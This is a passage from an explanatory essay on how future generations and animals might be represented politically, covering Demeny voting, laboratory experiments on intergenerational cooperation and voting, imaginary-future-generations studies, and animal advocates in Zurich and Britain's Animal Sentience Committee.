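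The incentive would probably weaken with each successive house. Suppose each house judged its predecessor from 30 years earlier, giving half the weight to its own opinion and half to what it expected the next house to think. A house 150 years ahead would then have a weight of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The members would also need to believe that the state would still exist and keep its promise. If the house could block any bill, it might often protect the status quo, which isn't always what later people need.

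Another way to represent the future is to change who votes. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. Under Demeny voting, which John and MacAskill list as worth more research, parents cast an extra vote for each child. In a country with 60 million adults and 15 million children, these proxy votes would make up 20% of the total. With a secret ballot, no one could check whether parents used them for their children. Even parents who did would be voting on behalf of people who might live for another 90 years, a very short time compared with the future John and MacAskill have in mind.

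### Testing cooperation with the future

None of these institutions has lasted long enough for anyone to measure its effect on distant generations. Researchers have instead used games in which one group decides how much to leave for the next.

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five people a shared pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The researchers ran 20 pools.

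About 68% of people took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full, and none were full by the fourth group. When each group voted instead, and everyone had to take the median amount proposed, all 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

A calculation explains much of the difference. Suppose people take either 10 or 20 units, and each has an independent 68% chance of taking 10. Without a vote, all five have to take 10, which happens 0.68⁵, or about 15%, of the time. With a vote, three are enough, and the chance rises to about 81%. People also proposed smaller amounts when they knew nobody could take advantage of them. With voting, 88% proposed a fair share or less, which raises the chance to about 99%.

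The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pools reliably. In another version of the experiment, three people followed a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues used these decisions to simulate 15 generations, only 1.5% of pools survived, compared with 84% when all five people obeyed the vote. An agreement to save resources in space for later generations could fail in the same way if one or two powerful countries stayed outside it.

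Later experiments support the main result. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports a laboratory version of the game without voting, played in groups of three. Only 5 of 17 games reached a second group, 2 reached a third, and none reached a fourth. When people could pay to punish others in their own group, 3 of 18 games reached the fourth. Punishment was a poor substitute for voting in this experiment, though it may be the only option when no authority can enforce a vote.

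*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports a repeat of the voting experiment with 415 people online. Some knew that the pool would refill if their group took 40 units or fewer. Others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. To separate the voting rule's direct effect from its effect on people's choices, Balmford and colleagues also applied the rule afterwards to the choices of people who hadn't voted. The table shows how often pools refilled in simulations that mixed the participants into new groups.

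| What people knew | No vote | Rule applied afterwards | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact limit | 19% | 33% | 90% |
| Only a range | 8% | 56% | 78% |

Most of the improvement came from changed behaviour when people knew the limit, and from the rule itself when they didn't, because the rule stopped a few greedy people from deciding the result.

In the real games with a known limit, voting groups refilled the pool 87.5% of the time, far more than 16.7%. But a pool with an independent 87.5% chance of surviving each generation would have only a 26% chance of surviving ten. Participants also voted directly, and Balmford and colleagues cite another experiment in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. That is a reason for caution about any trustee who has to please present voters.

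### Speaking for the next group

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested something closer to a trustee. It placed 180 students in 12 chains, each with five groups of three. The first group in each chain could share either ¥3,600 or ¥2,700. Whenever a group chose the larger sum, both options fell by ¥900 for the next group. Every group would get ¥2,700 if all of them chose the smaller sum, but the fifth would get nothing if all of them chose the larger.

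In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Groups in these chains chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% in the other five chains. The other members also spoke more favourably of that option when someone represented the future. The spokespeople shared in their group's money, so many of them did the job at their own expense.

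But the spokespeople announced their role at the start, and the other students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Also, if the choices in a chain were independent, a 60% chance of choosing well each time would mean only about an 8% chance of choosing well five times in a row.

Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017) tried the method in a Japanese municipality. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a random half of 950 people in Taiwan to imagine the lives of future generations. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, though nobody in the survey had to pay one. They also review studies of the method elsewhere. It helped in rural Bangladesh but did little in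 the country's cities, and other research found that it didn't increase donations to environmental groups.

People might care more about the future if they expected to live in it. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants had a 50% chance of inheriting a resource after deciding how much of it to leave. This chance made them leave more, except when they heard recordings of people chatting. Much longer lives could therefore make present people better guardians of the future, but would also give them less reason to hand over power to anyone born later.

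In all these games, everyone knew that the next group wanted money. The experiments therefore test whether people will make sacrifices for their successors, but they can't show whether a trustee would know what people in a thousand years would value.

### Trustees for animals

Animals already exist, but they can't vote, sue or explain what they want. A trustee could do some of this for them. From 1992 the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in cruelty cases. In one case he represented a dead pike against the angler who had spent about ten minutes landing it, and he lost. In 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to give every canton such a lawyer, and Zurich abolished its own post later that year.

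Britain chose a weaker design. A 2022 law set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals. Ministers must respond to its reports in Parliament, but they don't have to change the policy. As with the Welsh commissioner, the government appoints the people who review its policies.

A trustee for animals has an easier job than a trustee for future people in one respect, because researchers can study living animals but not people who don't exist yet. Researchers can let hens choose between different cages or floors, see how hard the hens will push to reach a nest, and measure injuries and stress. An independent scientist could use this evidence to show that a trustee was neglecting the hens.

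Future people will eventually be able to speak for themselves. They can repeal a bad law, condemn a trustee who failed them or reduce a pension. Animals will never be able to do any of this, so their trustee would always answer to humans. Leaving decisions open doesn't help animals either. If people postpone a decision about factory farming, later humans will make it, and animals will keep suffering in the meantime.

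Animals' interests also conflict with voters' interests more directly than those of future generations do. Most people want their descendants to live well, and conserving a forest may benefit both generations. A trustee for animals who tried to close factory farms would be opposing something that most voters pay for every week. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, so a trustee with one vote per animal could overrule all of humanity, and people would be very unlikely to agree to that. They might instead accept a few fixed protections that courts could enforce, such as a ban on the cruellest cages.

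The question of who will exist arises for animals too. Most farmed animals exist only because people breed them. A trustee who ended chicken farming would spare future chickens from suffering by preventing almost all of them from being born. People who think these chickens' lives are worse than never existing would welcome this, but those who think better farms could give them good lives might want reform instead.

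In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens, with humans who know them well interpreting what they want. They compare wild animals to independent nations, whose territory humans should respect. Respecting that territory would protect a forest from loggers, but one trustee couldn't serve both the foxes and the rabbits living there, because their needs conflict.
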